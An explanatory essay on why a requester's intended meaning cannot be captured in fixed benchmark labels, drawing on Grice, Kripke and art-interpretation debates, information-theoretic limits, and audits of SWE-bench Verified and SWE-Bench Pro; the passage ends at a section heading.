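# Why a user's intended meaning resists being turned into a benchmark label

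## What can a request mean, and what is a benchmark label?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each item pairs an input, such as an exam question, with a label, which is the reference answer or verdict that a person or program scores the system's output against. This suits questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking. But much of what people type into a language model (an AI system that produces text in response to text) is a request for help with something of their own, such as a letter or a spreadsheet, and whether the help was good depends partly on what they meant. Often only they know what they meant, and they rarely write it down.

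Suppose a job applicant gives a chat assistant a cover letter of nearly two pages and types, "Cut this cover letter to one page." One paragraph explains why the applicant spent three years out of work. The applicant wants to keep that paragraph but does not say so. The applicant also wrongly believes that the employer won't accept a two-page letter, and would have left the letter alone had they known otherwise. In what follows, the *requester* is the person who wrote a request and wanted something from it.

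### Three readings of one request

The *literal reading* of a request is what its words call for by the ordinary rules of the language. Here, the words call for this letter on one page, so shrinking the type until everything fits would satisfy that reading.

The *intended reading* is what the requester meant by the words, including their purpose in using them. The applicant meant a page that an employer could comfortably read and that still explained the three missing years. The *hidden goal* is the part of that purpose that the recorded request leaves out, which here is keeping the paragraph.

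The *idealized reading* is what the requester would ask for if they knew more and had thought it over. An applicant who knew the employer's real limit would not have asked for a cut. Nobody had this reading in mind at the time, and it describes a choice in circumstances that did not arise. Philosophers who explain what is good for a person by what that person would prefer if informed therefore have to decide how much information to add.

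Even the literal reading takes some work to determine. In *Logic and Conversation*, a founding paper of pragmatics (the study of language in use), Grice (1975) considers the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice". A hearer who knows English but nothing about the occasion can tell that some male person or animal either has a bad trait he cannot shake off or has part of his body caught in a tool. To know fully what the speaker said, the hearer also needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker spoke, and which meaning the phrase had on that occasion. With the cover letter, a reader has to know which file "this" refers to, whether a page is A4 or US Letter, and that "cut" means "shorten". Once these are settled, anyone can check the literal reading by counting the pages.

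### What the words convey and what they are for

H. P. Grice, a British philosopher of language, wanted to explain how people mean more than they say. In his opening example, A asks how a mutual friend is getting on at the bank where he now works, and B replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. All B *said* about prison is that the friend hasn't been there. But B also suggested something, perhaps that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation, and Grice called this an *implicature*.

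Grice derives implicatures from the assumption that conversation is cooperative. Speakers fit what they say to the accepted purpose of the exchange. They give as much information as it needs and no more, say what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and make themselves clear. When a remark seems to break one of these rules and the hearer has no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, the hearer looks for a further thought that would make the remark fit if the speaker had it. Grice stated his rules for the exchange of information but thought the scheme had to be broadened to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others", and he compared the rules to what we expect in practical tasks. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, rather than two or six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* illustrates implicature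 with the request "Could you close the door?", to which people usually respond by closing the door rather than saying "Yes".

Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature applies to the cover letter. The requester has asked for one page, and nothing suggests that they are being uncooperative. An employer has to be able to read the letter, and seven-point type would make that difficult, so the requester must be assuming that the letter will be made to fit by cutting words. They can expect any reader to see this, and they have done nothing to prevent that conclusion. They have therefore implicated that the text should get shorter and the type should stay the same size. They could have cancelled the implicature, in Grice's term, by adding "shrink the type if you have to", without changing the wording of the original request.

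The same procedure does not reveal the hidden goal. On Grice's definition, a speaker implicates something only if three conditions hold: the hearer may presume that the speaker is cooperating, what the speaker said is consistent with that presumption only if they also have the further thought, and the speaker thinks the hearer can work this out. The applicant's wish to keep the paragraph about the gap fails the second condition, because the request makes sense without it. It very likely fails the third too, because the applicant has given the reader nothing from which to work it out. The paragraph's presence in the letter is not enough to reveal the wish, since the applicant presumably wanted every paragraph they included, and some have to be cut.

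The intended reading has two layers. One is what the requester meant the words to convey, which here is a shorter text in legible type. The other is the purpose behind the words, which includes getting an interview and not leaving three years unexplained. Grice makes a similar distinction. Two people mending a car together share an immediate aim, but their ultimate aims may be independent or even conflict, since each may want to drive off and leave the other stranded. They can cooperate without knowing what the other wants the car for. Similarly, an assistant's output could respect everything the applicant conveyed and still lack the paragraph that mattered most to them. The applicant would not have wanted that letter, even though it matched what they asked for. There is a case for reserving "meaning" for the first layer, but the intended reading includes both because the requester judges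 the finished letter by both.

Implicatures also differ in how much a reader must know to catch them. Some accompany a form of words in any context, unless something special blocks them. Anyone told that "X is meeting a woman this evening" will normally assume that she is not X's wife, mother or sister. The implicature about legible type is close to this kind, since it would accompany almost any request to shorten a document. Others depend on the particular occasion. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a testimonial for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and says only that the pupil's command of English is excellent and his attendance at tutorials regular. The reader knows that the writer taught the pupil, so ignorance cannot explain the brevity. The writer also knows that the reader wants more. The remaining explanation is that he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy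 and would rather not write it down. A stranger who did not know who wrote the letter, or for what post, would miss this and see only mild praise.

Grice adds that an implicature can itself be indefinite. When several explanations would each make sense of what the speaker said, and the list of them is open, the speaker implicates only that one or another of them is true. The applicant who wanted one page may have believed that the employer had set a limit, thought the letter rambled, or heard that recruiters never turn the sheet over. The wording of the request is consistent with all of these. Anyone who records one of them as "what the request implied" has written down something more definite than the words conveyed, even if the guess about the applicant is correct.

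### When the words miss their target

So far the intended reading has added to the literal one, but it can also replace part of it. Suppose the applicant had been more careful and added "Leave the last paragraph alone", believing that the explanation of the gap came last, when in fact a two-line sign-off did. Read literally, the instruction applies to the sign-off, but the applicant meant the explanation of the gap.

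Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, supplied the terms for such cases. The *semantic referent* of an expression is what it picks out by the rules of the language on that occasion. The *speaker's referent* is the thing the speaker wishes to talk about and, in the definition quoted in the lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, "believes fulfills the conditions for being the semantic referent". In the applicant's second sentence, the two referents differ because of a false belief about the layout of a letter. Kripke built his distinction on Grice's distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. He illustrates Grice's with one burglar telling another "The cops are around the corner". The words mean that the police are around the corner, but the burglar may well have meant that it was time to leave.

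Kripke was responding to Keith Donnellan's argument against Bertrand Russell's analysis of descriptions. Donnellan had pointed out that people successfully use a phrase like "her husband" to talk about a man who is not her husband. Kripke concluded that such examples do not by themselves refute Russell, because what a speaker refers to can differ from what the speaker's words mean. He drew from this the rule that we should not call an expression ambiguous unless something forces us to. Grice likewise preferred to explain "a woman" and "a house" with one sense plus an implicature rather than three separate senses.

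The rule matters for requests because it keeps us from treating their readings as senses of the sentence. The sentence has only its literal meaning, and everything beyond that is a fact about the applicant and the occasion. "One page", for example, has no special meaning that includes a paragraph about unemployment. A linguist with a perfect command of English therefore has no special authority on what else the applicant meant.

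A more exact language would still leave a gap between what people say and what they mean. Kripke imagined languages for which Russell's theory of descriptions is true by stipulation, including one in which speakers cannot use the word "the" and must spell out the full analysis each time. He argued that we could still expect their speakers to refer to things with descriptions that did not fit, since they can also have false beliefs. By the same reasoning, an applicant who had to state every request in a formal notation could still misidentify the paragraph, and could just as easily leave it out.

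### The reading that an outsider can reach

Suppose someone finds the request in a log with only the letter attached. They can't consult the applicant, but they can ask what a competent reader would take the applicant to mean from the recorded text alone. This is the *attributed reading*. It includes more than the literal reading, because a competent reader will work out the point about legible type, but it may differ from the intended reading.

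Philosophers of art have long disputed how these two are related, though they discuss novels and films rather than requests. *Actual intentionalists* hold that artists' actual intentions are relevant to interpreting what they make, as Carroll puts it in *Interpretation and Intention* (2010). *Hypothetical intentionalists* hold that a work means whatever a suitable audience would most reasonably suppose its author to have intended, given the publicly available information about the author and the work. *Abductive Reasoning, Intentionalism and Meanings in Artwork* (2014) quotes Carroll as ascribing to both sides a "roughly Gricean conception of meaning", on which a person means something by intending an audience to come to believe it and to recognise that intention. They disagree about whether the author's actual intention or the best hypothesis about it makes an interpretation correct.

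The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* describes how hypothetical intentionalists changed the audience they appeal to when interpreting a work. William Tolhurst's early version, proposed in 1979, used the audience the author meant to address. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food, and on Tolhurst's view it counts as satire because readers with the background Swift expected would take it as satire. But if the intended audience is tiny and shares secrets with the author, the meaning of a published work becomes private. Later versions therefore use an ideal audience that knows the public facts and sets private ones aside.

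The standard objection to hypothetical intentionalism is that an author's private diary could show the best hypothesis to be wrong, leaving no reason to keep it. Jerrold Levinson, the view's leading defender, replied by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. The diary establishes what the *utterer* meant, but the ideal audience's best hypothesis still determines what the *utterance* meant, even after the diary is found. The debate continues. *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism* (2025) defends Levinson against the charge that excluding the author's own statements of intention is arbitrary, but concedes that the view has difficulties over what is true in a fiction.

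In the cover-letter case, the diary is the applicant's message the next morning, "Where has the bit about my gap gone?" Levinson's distinction fits this case well. The message is good evidence that the applicant wanted the paragraph to stay, but it does not change the meaning of the request as an utterance, which never included keeping the paragraph. The attributed reading and the intended reading are thus answers to separate questions, and neither is a faulty version of the other. The error is to report the attributed reading as though it were the intended one.

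When the text is a request, actual intentionalists have an advantage that they lack with novels. One of their main arguments compares reading to conversation, where the ordinary aim is to grasp what the other person intends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even those who think an author's intention is irrelevant to art accept this about conversation. They object that a novel is a monologue. A request to an assistant is a turn in a conversation, and the person who made it is waiting for the result, so there is a strong case for treating what they actually intended as the standard. Once somebody copies the request into a dataset, however, it becomes much more like a novel, because the text is complete, the author is absent, and readers have only the public evidence.

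Moderate actual intentionalists give weight to a requester's actual intention, but only if it meshes with the text of the request. This requirement rules out the extreme view that a request means whatever its author later says it means. Philosophers call that view Humpty-Dumptyism, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who insists that a word means just what he chooses. If Agatha Christie had announced that Hercule Poirot was a Martian in disguise, nothing in the novels would strictly contradict her, but the claim would connect with too little in them to become part of their meaning. Similarly, an applicant who asks "Cut this cover letter to one page" and says afterwards that they had wanted it in French may be sincere, but the request can't be read that way. The wish to keep a paragraph does mesh with the request, since cutting means choosing what stays.

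The attributed reading of a request also depends on what record the reader has, so it can be defined only relative to a stated record. Carroll objected that the line between public and private evidence is blurred, and Levinson answered that the public context consists of what the author appears to have wanted the audience to know about how the work came about. Requests raise the same problem. If the applicant told the assistant last week that the three-year gap worried them, a competent reader who has that conversation will attribute to them a wish to keep the paragraph, but an otherwise competent reader who has only today's message will not.

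When two hypotheses about an author's intention are equally well supported, hypothetical intentionalists choose the one that makes the work artistically better. Critics such as Stephen Davies have argued that the theory then becomes a search for the most valuable interpretation. Similarly, a reader of the bare request who cannot tell which paragraph mattered can choose the better-written letter. That choice may be sensible, but it is a judgement about the letters and no longer about what this applicant meant.

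Verdicts on the same outputs differ across the four readings. In the table, the record consists of the request and the letter, with no earlier conversation.

| What the assistant returns | Literal | Attributed | Intended | Idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full text on one page in seven-point type | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| One legible page without the paragraph on the gap | pass | pass | fail | fail |
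| One legible page that keeps the paragraph and trims the rest | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| The letter uncut, with a note that the employer accepts two pages | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The second row is the difficult one for anyone building a test, because a program that counts pages and a careful stranger would both accept that letter, but the applicant would send it back.

### The parts of a label

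Using a label requires an item, a reference and a scoring rule. The *item*, *x*, is everything the system receives, which for the cover letter is the sentence and the attached file. The stored *reference*, *r*, may be a correct answer, a model response or a verdict. The *scoring rule*, *s*, takes an output and the reference and returns a score. If *f* is the system under test, its score on the item is *s*(*f*(*x*), *r*). A benchmark's headline figure is typically the average of these scores over all its items.

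Three requirements make this useful as measurement. Whoever writes the test fixes the reference and the rule beforehand, so that nobody can change the standard to favor an answer they like. Both are the same for every system, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference between systems. Finally, anyone can apply them without the requester, so the formula has no term for the requester and another laboratory can rerun the test years later.

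This causes no problem in arithmetic. Take the item "What is 17 × 24?", with the reference answer 408 and a rule that gives one point for a match. A shopkeeper ordering tiles and a pupil checking homework may ask it for different reasons, but 408 is the right answer for both. The pupil might have been better served by seeing the working, so even here the label does not capture everything a requester could want. But the label is only meant to record whether the number is correct, which does not depend on who asked.

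The cover letter is different because no single reference fits every applicant. Two applicants could send the same letter with the same sentence, one wanting to keep the paragraph on the gap and the other now embarrassed by it and glad to lose it. If both were shown the legible page without that paragraph, the first would reject it and the second would accept it. The item *x* is the same in both cases, so a single reference *r* gives the page a single score, and any score contradicts one of the applicants. A better scoring rule would not help, because it would still have only the output and the reference to work from. A test author could assign the item to the first applicant and store that applicant's verdict. The label would then be true of a real person, but the system under test would have received no information about which applicant it was serving.

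The second difference is more practical. The letter has many acceptable one-page versions, so no stored text can serve as the reference in the way that 408 does. A test author can instead specify in advance either a property for a program to check, such as a page count of one, or a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, for someone to apply to each new output. A rubric sets the criteria before the test, but someone still has to read each letter to reach a verdict on it.

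### Who gives the verdict

When the person who made the request judges the output, their label or rating is a *first-party judgement*. Any other person or program that judges the output is a *third-party grader*. The contractors who ranked answers to other people's prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT model were third-party graders, and so is the script that counts pages. An *LLM judge* is a language model used as a third-party grader. It receives the request, the output and usually some instructions or a rubric, and returns a score or a preference. A professional recruiter who grades the applicant's letter is also a third party, despite knowing far more about cover letters than the applicant does, because the applicant made the request.

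Each of these sources can in principle record only some readings. A stored answer or an automatic check can record the literal reading very well, if that reading is definite enough to test. The page counter always gets the number of pages right, but its result is misleading when someone describes it as a measure of whether the applicant got what they asked for, because text set in seven-point type still gets full marks.

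A human third-party grader can also record the literal reading, and then the attributed one. For the attributed reading, the grader is in the position of the hypothetical intentionalist's audience, forming the best hypothesis the record allows about what the applicant meant. If the hypothesis is true, the grader's label will agree with the applicant's own verdict, but the label is still a record of the hypothesis. Somebody would need evidence from outside the record to learn that the hypothesis was true, and a grader who had that evidence would no longer be working from the text alone.

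An LLM judge can record the same readings as a human third party and has the same limit, which comes from the information it receives rather than how well it reasons. A stronger model may catch implicatures that a hurried contractor misses, which would make its labels of the attributed reading better. But if the record is equally compatible with an applicant who wants the paragraph kept and one who wants it removed, better reasoning can't determine which the applicant wants. Adding the missing fact to the record, for instance by including the previous week's conversation, would help a human grader in the same way.

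In principle, only a first-party judgement can record the intended reading directly, because only the requester knows it without inferring it from the text. In practice, a requester may answer carelessly, or may have had no view about a particular paragraph until they saw the letter without it. The form of the label also matters. A bare thumbs-down from the applicant records that the output failed but not why, so a reader of the dataset might blame the prose style. A comment such as "I needed the paragraph about my gap" also records the hidden goal.

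None of these sources, as they stand, can provide the idealized reading. The applicant would approve the one-page letter that keeps the paragraph, because they still believe in a page limit that does not exist. A recruiter who knows the employer's rules could mark the letter down for being cut at all, and that label would include a fact the applicant lacked. But it would also include the recruiter's guess about what the applicant would have done with that fact, and an applicant who learns that two pages are allowed might still prefer the shorter version.

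## Why is the user's goal missing from a fixed dataset?

The applicant never typed that they wanted to keep the paragraph about the gap, so the record doesn't contain that wish. To turn the record into a test item, people copy, clean, cut and select the request, and most of these steps remove something that could have helped a reader guess what the applicant wanted.

### From the text box to the test set

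*Taking Search to Task* (2023), a paper on how people use search engines, describes a person's activity as a tree. At the top is a large task, such as arranging a vacation in Austin. Below it are smaller tasks, such as booking flights, and at the bottom are observable actions, including queries and clicks but also reading a book or talking to a friend. People seldom write the tree down, and they may not have worked it all out when they begin. A job applicant who types "Cut this cover letter to one page" states only an action at the bottom. They leave out the goal of getting the job, which is near the top, and their worry about a three-year gap in their work history, which is somewhere in between.

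A log records only what passes through the system that keeps it. In *User Behaviour and Task Characteristics*, He and Yilmaz (2017) measured part of this loss. They installed a browser extension on participants' laptops for five days and asked them each day to match every logged search and page visit to the task it had served. Participants had issued no search query in 41% of the tasks, so a log of queries alone would have missed those tasks. Similarly, a chat log would contain the applicant's sentence and the attached file, but not the job advertisement open in the next tab or the phone call in which a friend said the gap looked bad.

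Before anyone can share the log, someone has to remove the personal details. In a cover letter these include the applicant's name, the employers and probably the dates. If the paragraph on the gap mentions an illness or a dying parent, that has to be removed too, and readers then have little reason to think the paragraph mattered more than the others. He and Yilmaz let participants delete any entry they did not want to share and block whole websites in advance, partly to build trust. This was reasonable, but the entries people would rather hide may well be the ones that show what they wanted.

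Dataset publishers also remove duplicates, so that one popular request does not count a thousand times. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) did this when it pooled 49 older datasets into one test of whether language models understand intent. But suppose a careers office gives the same template letter to a hundred former carers, who all paste it into an assistant with the same one-sentence request. Some want the paragraph about their employment gap and some don't. Deduplication keeps one copy and discards the evidence that people who typed the same words wanted different things, and in what proportions.

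Many tests have room for only one message and one answer. Cutting the conversation to fit removes last week's remark that the gap was a worry, the next morning's complaint that the paragraph had gone, and any goal that formed during the exchange. It is also hard to know where to cut. When He and Yilmaz's participants marked out their own tasks, the tasks lasted longer and contained more queries and more switching than earlier studies of logs had reported. Analysts who guess where tasks begin and end in a log may therefore often split a single task.

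Random sampling leaves the selected items intact but separates them from others that might have helped explain them. Selecting by difficulty is riskier. To build a smaller, harder test of 470 items, Yin and colleagues started from those that every open-source model they ran had failed at the first attempt. A model can fail because an item is hard, but also because its label is wrong or the text does not settle the answer, so selecting failures collects all three kinds of item. Discarding every request with an unclear purpose makes the labels more reliable, but the remaining requests are less like what people type.

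The item has lost most of its context by the time it reaches a labeller, who can add only a guess based on what is left. Russell and colleagues, quoted by He and Yilmaz, compared searchers' labels for their own sessions with labels from outsiders. They concluded that searchers label most accurately and that an outsider has great difficulty inferring "what the actual user task goal is". Several outsiders may agree on a guess, but their agreement does not show that it is right.

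### The limit on any label

How well could a perfect labeller do? Let *u* be the request, *c* the rest of the recorded context and *g* the requester's goal, treated here as one entry on a list. P(*g* | *u*, *c*) is the probability of a goal given everything in the record. One can think of it as a share: of all the people who would leave exactly this record, how many wanted *g*? A labeller who sees *u* and *c* and writes down the goal *ℓ* is right for the share of requesters who had that goal. No share is larger than the largest one, so

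P(*ℓ* = *g* | *u*, *c*) ≤ max P(*g* | *u*, *c*),

where the maximum runs over all the goals on the list. The best policy is always to name the commonest goal. Taking a vote among labellers, or drawing a goal at random, does not beat it, because each guess is still right only as often as its goal occurs, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

For the cover letter, take three invented goals. Half of the applicants who would leave this record want the paragraph on the gap kept whole, 30% want it left out, and 20% want it reduced to a sentence. The best label is "keep it whole", and it is right half the time. The usual measure of the remaining uncertainty is Shannon's entropy, which multiplies each probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and adds the results:

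0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits.

A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and three equally likely goals would have 1.58 bits. Someone reading this request and letter is therefore almost as unsure of the user's goal as if all three were equally likely.

Further work on the record does not help. Suppose a person or program takes the record and produces from it some new text *z*, such as a summary, a rubric or ten pages of reasoning about the applicant's state of mind. Since *z* depends on the goal only through the record, a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

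I(*g*; *z*) ≤ I(*g*; *u*, *c*).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality applies to the cleaning and cutting described above, and also to a very capable LLM judge. The judge still needs general knowledge of people to tell that the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. That knowledge lets the judge get closer to the limit but doesn't raise the limit.

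The limit applies to labels that name the goal, but verdicts on particular outputs can be more accurate. All three kinds of applicant would reject the letter in seven-point type, so "fail" is right for everyone. A page that doesn't mention the gap suits only the 30% who wanted it left out, so "fail" is right 70% of the time. A page with the whole paragraph suits half the applicants, so either verdict is right half the time. A benchmark could therefore have very accurate labels because most of its outputs are like the seven-point letter, where the hidden goal doesn't affect the verdict.

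If two applicants send the same letter and sentence but have opposite wishes about the paragraph, a procedure that works only from the record can be right at most half the time on average. It must return the same label for both, or draw from the same odds for both, however many experts take part. It is hard to say how often this happens with real requests. He and Yilmaz found that tasks with similar descriptions could vary greatly in their characteristics, which in their questionnaire ranged from urgency to how well the person already knew the topic. This doesn't show that identical words can hide opposite goals, but it does suggest that a short description leaves out much of what distinguishes one person's task from another's.

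### An email from the employer

Suppose the record also included an email in which the employer asks candidates to account for any breaks in employment. The probabilities, again invented, might then be 0.9 for keeping the paragraph whole and 0.05 for each of the other goals. The best label would be right nine times in ten, and the uncertainty would fall to 0.57 bits, even though the labeller is no more skilled than before.

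That is the gain for applicants who received such an email. Suppose they make up 40% of the original group, and the record now also shows that the other 60% received no such email. The shares for the whole group must still average 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which determines the shares for the other 60%.

| | Request and letter only | Email asks about breaks (40%) | No such email (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paragraph whole | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
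| Leave it out | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Reduce it to a sentence | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Best label is right | 50% | 90% | 47% |
| Uncertainty left | 1.49 bits | 0.57 bits | 1.52 bits |

Over the whole group, the best labels are now right 64% of the time, up from 50%, and the average uncertainty falls to 1.14 bits. Extra context never lowers the highest possible accuracy on average, but it can lower it for some people. Here the labeller is slightly less sure than before about applicants without the email, and would now guess that the paragraph should be left out.

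### What fixed datasets record instead

Test designers have mostly responded by labelling something easier than the user's goal. One approach is to build requests around conditions that a program can check. IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023, has about 500 prompts with 25 types of such conditions, such as a minimum word count or a keyword that must appear a set number of times. It is now mainly of historical interest. Successors such as IFBench, from the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, added new conditions but still use a program to grade responses. These tests check part of what a request literally says, but not what the user wanted to achieve with it.

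The other approach, called intent classification, sorts requests into a few broad purposes. Its datasets developed around services such as flight booking and banking, where a company needs to know whether a customer wants to block a card or check a balance, and a short category is enough. Yin and colleagues object that most of these datasets cover one narrow domain, and that their labels are typically one to three words long and hard to understand outside it. For example, in a dataset about why scientists cite one another's papers, the label "uses" means that the author cites a paper to use its data or methods. Yin and colleagues rewrote about 2,000 such labels as fuller statements, following each dataset's original instructions to annotators, and turned every item into a multiple-choice question with up to ten options.

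The rewriting makes the categories intelligible and lets them be compared across domains. It can't reveal anything more about why a particular scientist cited a particular paper, because the new statement comes from the old label and the instructions, with no input from the scientist. The human score used for comparison, 81.1%, has a similar limitation, because Yin and colleagues estimated it from human scores and rates of agreement among annotators in the source datasets. Models are still being tested only on recovering categories. This is evidently hard, since even the best models stayed below 60% on the main test of 12,909 items.

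In such a dataset, the cover letter would get a label like "to shorten a document". This label is correct for all three kinds of applicant, since merging their goals adds the probabilities, which here sum to 1. But it cannot distinguish a letter the applicant would send to the employer from one they would send back to the assistant.

### When the label demands more than the request

Coding benchmarks have a different fault, which is that their labels can contain requirements the requester never stated and may not have cared about. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, each request is an *issue*, such as a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The label is a set of automatic tests, including those that came with the *pull request*, the code change that resolved the issue. The system being evaluated receives the issue and the code from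 before the fix, but not the tests, and its solution must pass all of them. The tests check for what the developers built, which may be more than the requester asked for, or something else.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described this problem in 2024. Many issues left important details unspecified, and the tests were often too specific or unrelated to the issue. OpenAI had three expert engineers review each of 1,699 problems and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research institute's own runs of the benchmark, notes that 93 developers took part in the review and gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the 500 problems still had errors.

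That estimate now looks too low. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a new audit of 138 of the 500 problems, each examined by at least six engineers. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set even if every problem outside the audit is sound. The faults break down as follows:

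- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced a detail of implementation that a correct solution did not need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention.
- In 5.1%, the fault was of some other kind.

Unstated requirements, which cover the first two groups, account for 54.3% of the audited problems, or about 75 of the 138. This percentage does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI audited problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails. Those 75 problems are 15% of all 500 in the benchmark, but the audit did not examine the other 362.

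One of OpenAI's examples concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user pointed out that its diagram generator ignored type hints, the notes that say what kind of value a variable holds, and showed the output they wanted. The developers' fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, which the user had presumably never heard of, and the tests import that function by name. A system that produces exactly the diagram the user asked for, but has no function with that name, fails before the tests run. In another case, from the mathematics library SymPy, one pull request resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the test item quotes only one.

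A system can still pass such a test if it learned the requirement somewhere else. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request did not explicitly call for. The model's reasoning referred to Django having added such a parameter around version 4.1. This is consistent with the limit on labels and guesses, since training had in effect added the missing context. But a system that understood the user just as well without having seen the project's later history would score lower.

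OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Software agents working under human supervision found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate review by engineers, five to a task, found them in 34.1%. The share due to unstated requirements is less clear here. OpenAI lists four main faults: tests stricter than the request, requests that omit what the tests demand, tests that check too little, and misleading requests. Its text gives shares only for tests that check too little, which were 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Subtracting these leaves 23% to 25% for everything else, including misleading requests. In one misleading request, the task description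 showed a line of text beginning with one space but the hidden tests expected two, so the requirement was stated incorrectly rather than left out. Unstated requirements are therefore probably the main fault in somewhat less than a quarter of the tasks, but the exact share can't be calculated from these figures because the engineers often gave one task several labels.

Other evidence on SWE-Bench Pro is weaker but consistent with this. Faros AI, which sells its own method of scoring code, examined 152 solutions that the tests had rejected but its LLM judge had rated highly. *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* reports that language models classified 23% of them as working solutions with a different design from the official one. Under the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a commenter who reports auditing the full set says 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable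 because of ambiguity or narrow tests, and compares passing them to reading the maintainers' minds. The post's author checked 100 random tasks with Claude's help and mainly criticizes tests that barely check the requested behaviour. Tests that are too lenient matter too, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) indicates.

OpenAI attributes the problem to the source of the data. Issues and pull requests are part of a collaboration, often involving long discussions between contributors and maintainers, and the tests in a pull request check one particular change. When a benchmark uses those tests without the discussions, every other solution has to conform to one team's choices.

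### Does richer context solve the problem?

If a record has too little context, a test author can add more. The employer's email shows that this works, and the mathematics allows a labeller's accuracy to reach 100%. With the applicant's inbox, earlier drafts and last week's conversation, a labeller might rarely be wrong.

SWE-Bench Pro was an attempt to supply the missing context. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts used the raw material for each task to write a problem statement and a list of requirements, with enough detail to reproduce the official solution without dictating how to write the code. The audits suggest that this is hard to get right. OpenAI found many tasks in which the tests still demanded something the text left out, while *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports requirements that go far beyond anything the tests check. The experts also added the context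 by working back from a finished solution, which is possible in programming because the hidden requirements are written down in the test files. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, therefore wants every published score to come with an account of the hidden requirements that its tests assume, and notes that OpenAI released its findings on both benchmarks without saying which tasks had which faults. The cover letter has no such file to disclose, so somebody would have to ask the applicant, or collect enough information about the applicant's life to make asking unnecessary.

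Collecting the extra context intrudes on other people's privacy as well as the applicant's. Whoever wrote the employer's email never agreed to appear in a dataset, and neither did the friend on the phone. Removing names and details before release would protect them, but the useful evidence is often in those details, so thorough redaction will also remove some of the information the extra context added.

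Such a test is also hard to reuse. A test author can avoid redaction by keeping the data private, but then no other laboratory can rerun the test. Ganhotra makes this complaint about the internal coding benchmarks that AI companies now report alongside public ones, because nobody outside the companies can check the internal scores. A rich item is also tied to one person at one time. Once the applicant gets the job or decides to stop apologising for the gap, the inbox still supports the old label, but the label no longer describes what the applicant would want if they wrote the same sentence today. Inventing the applicant and the inbox would avoid the privacy problem and make the goal certain, because the test's author would have written it first, but the goal would then be the author's rather than a real user's.

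## Why does agreement among graders not show that they understood the user?

Most test authors give graders only the recorded request, without collecting the applicant's inbox or inventing an applicant. They measure how often the graders agree and treat high agreement as a sign that the labels are sound. In the cover letter example, graders can agree every time and still be wrong about what half the applicants meant.

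### What a grader does with a request

A grader receives the request "Cut this cover letter to one page", the original letter, and an assistant's one-page version that leaves out the paragraph about an employment gap. Before judging the page, the grader has to decide what the applicant wanted. The grader infers part of this from the wording and part from default assumptions, such as that a shorter letter should keep the most relevant experience. The rest comes from personal habit. A grader who used to hire people may think that gaps need explaining, while one who has learned never to apologize in a cover letter may prefer the letter without the paragraph. The grader then compares the page with the letter they think the applicant wanted, so the stored label records what that particular grader took the request to mean.

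Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychology and survey research to separate these influences. In their model, the label that a grader gives an item is

*Y* = *μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*,

where *μ* is the true label, *β* is error caused by the item itself (for example, because it is ambiguous), *ρ* is the grader's stable tendencies, and *σ* is momentary error from things like tiredness. Take *μ* to be the applicant's own verdict. If we subtract one grader's label from another's, *μ* and *β* cancel, because they are the same for both graders. Disagreement can therefore expose habits and lapses, but it can't expose an error that the item causes in everyone. Averaging many graders has the same limit, since habits and lapses tend to cancel out while *β* remains. Chew and colleagues illustrate *β* with two annotators who make the same mistake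 about an ambiguous claim. The applicant's unstated wish to keep a paragraph causes errors of this kind.

Benchmarks sometimes treat a guess about the user's intention as the correct answer. For *SESSIONINTENTBENCH*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model look at the sequence of products that Amazon shoppers viewed and write down their likely intentions at each step. Paid workers then rated the output on a scale from "yes" to "no", judging, for example, whether an intention fitted the next product. Yang and colleagues call the results ground-truth labels, although they never consulted the shoppers.

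### InstructGPT's contractors

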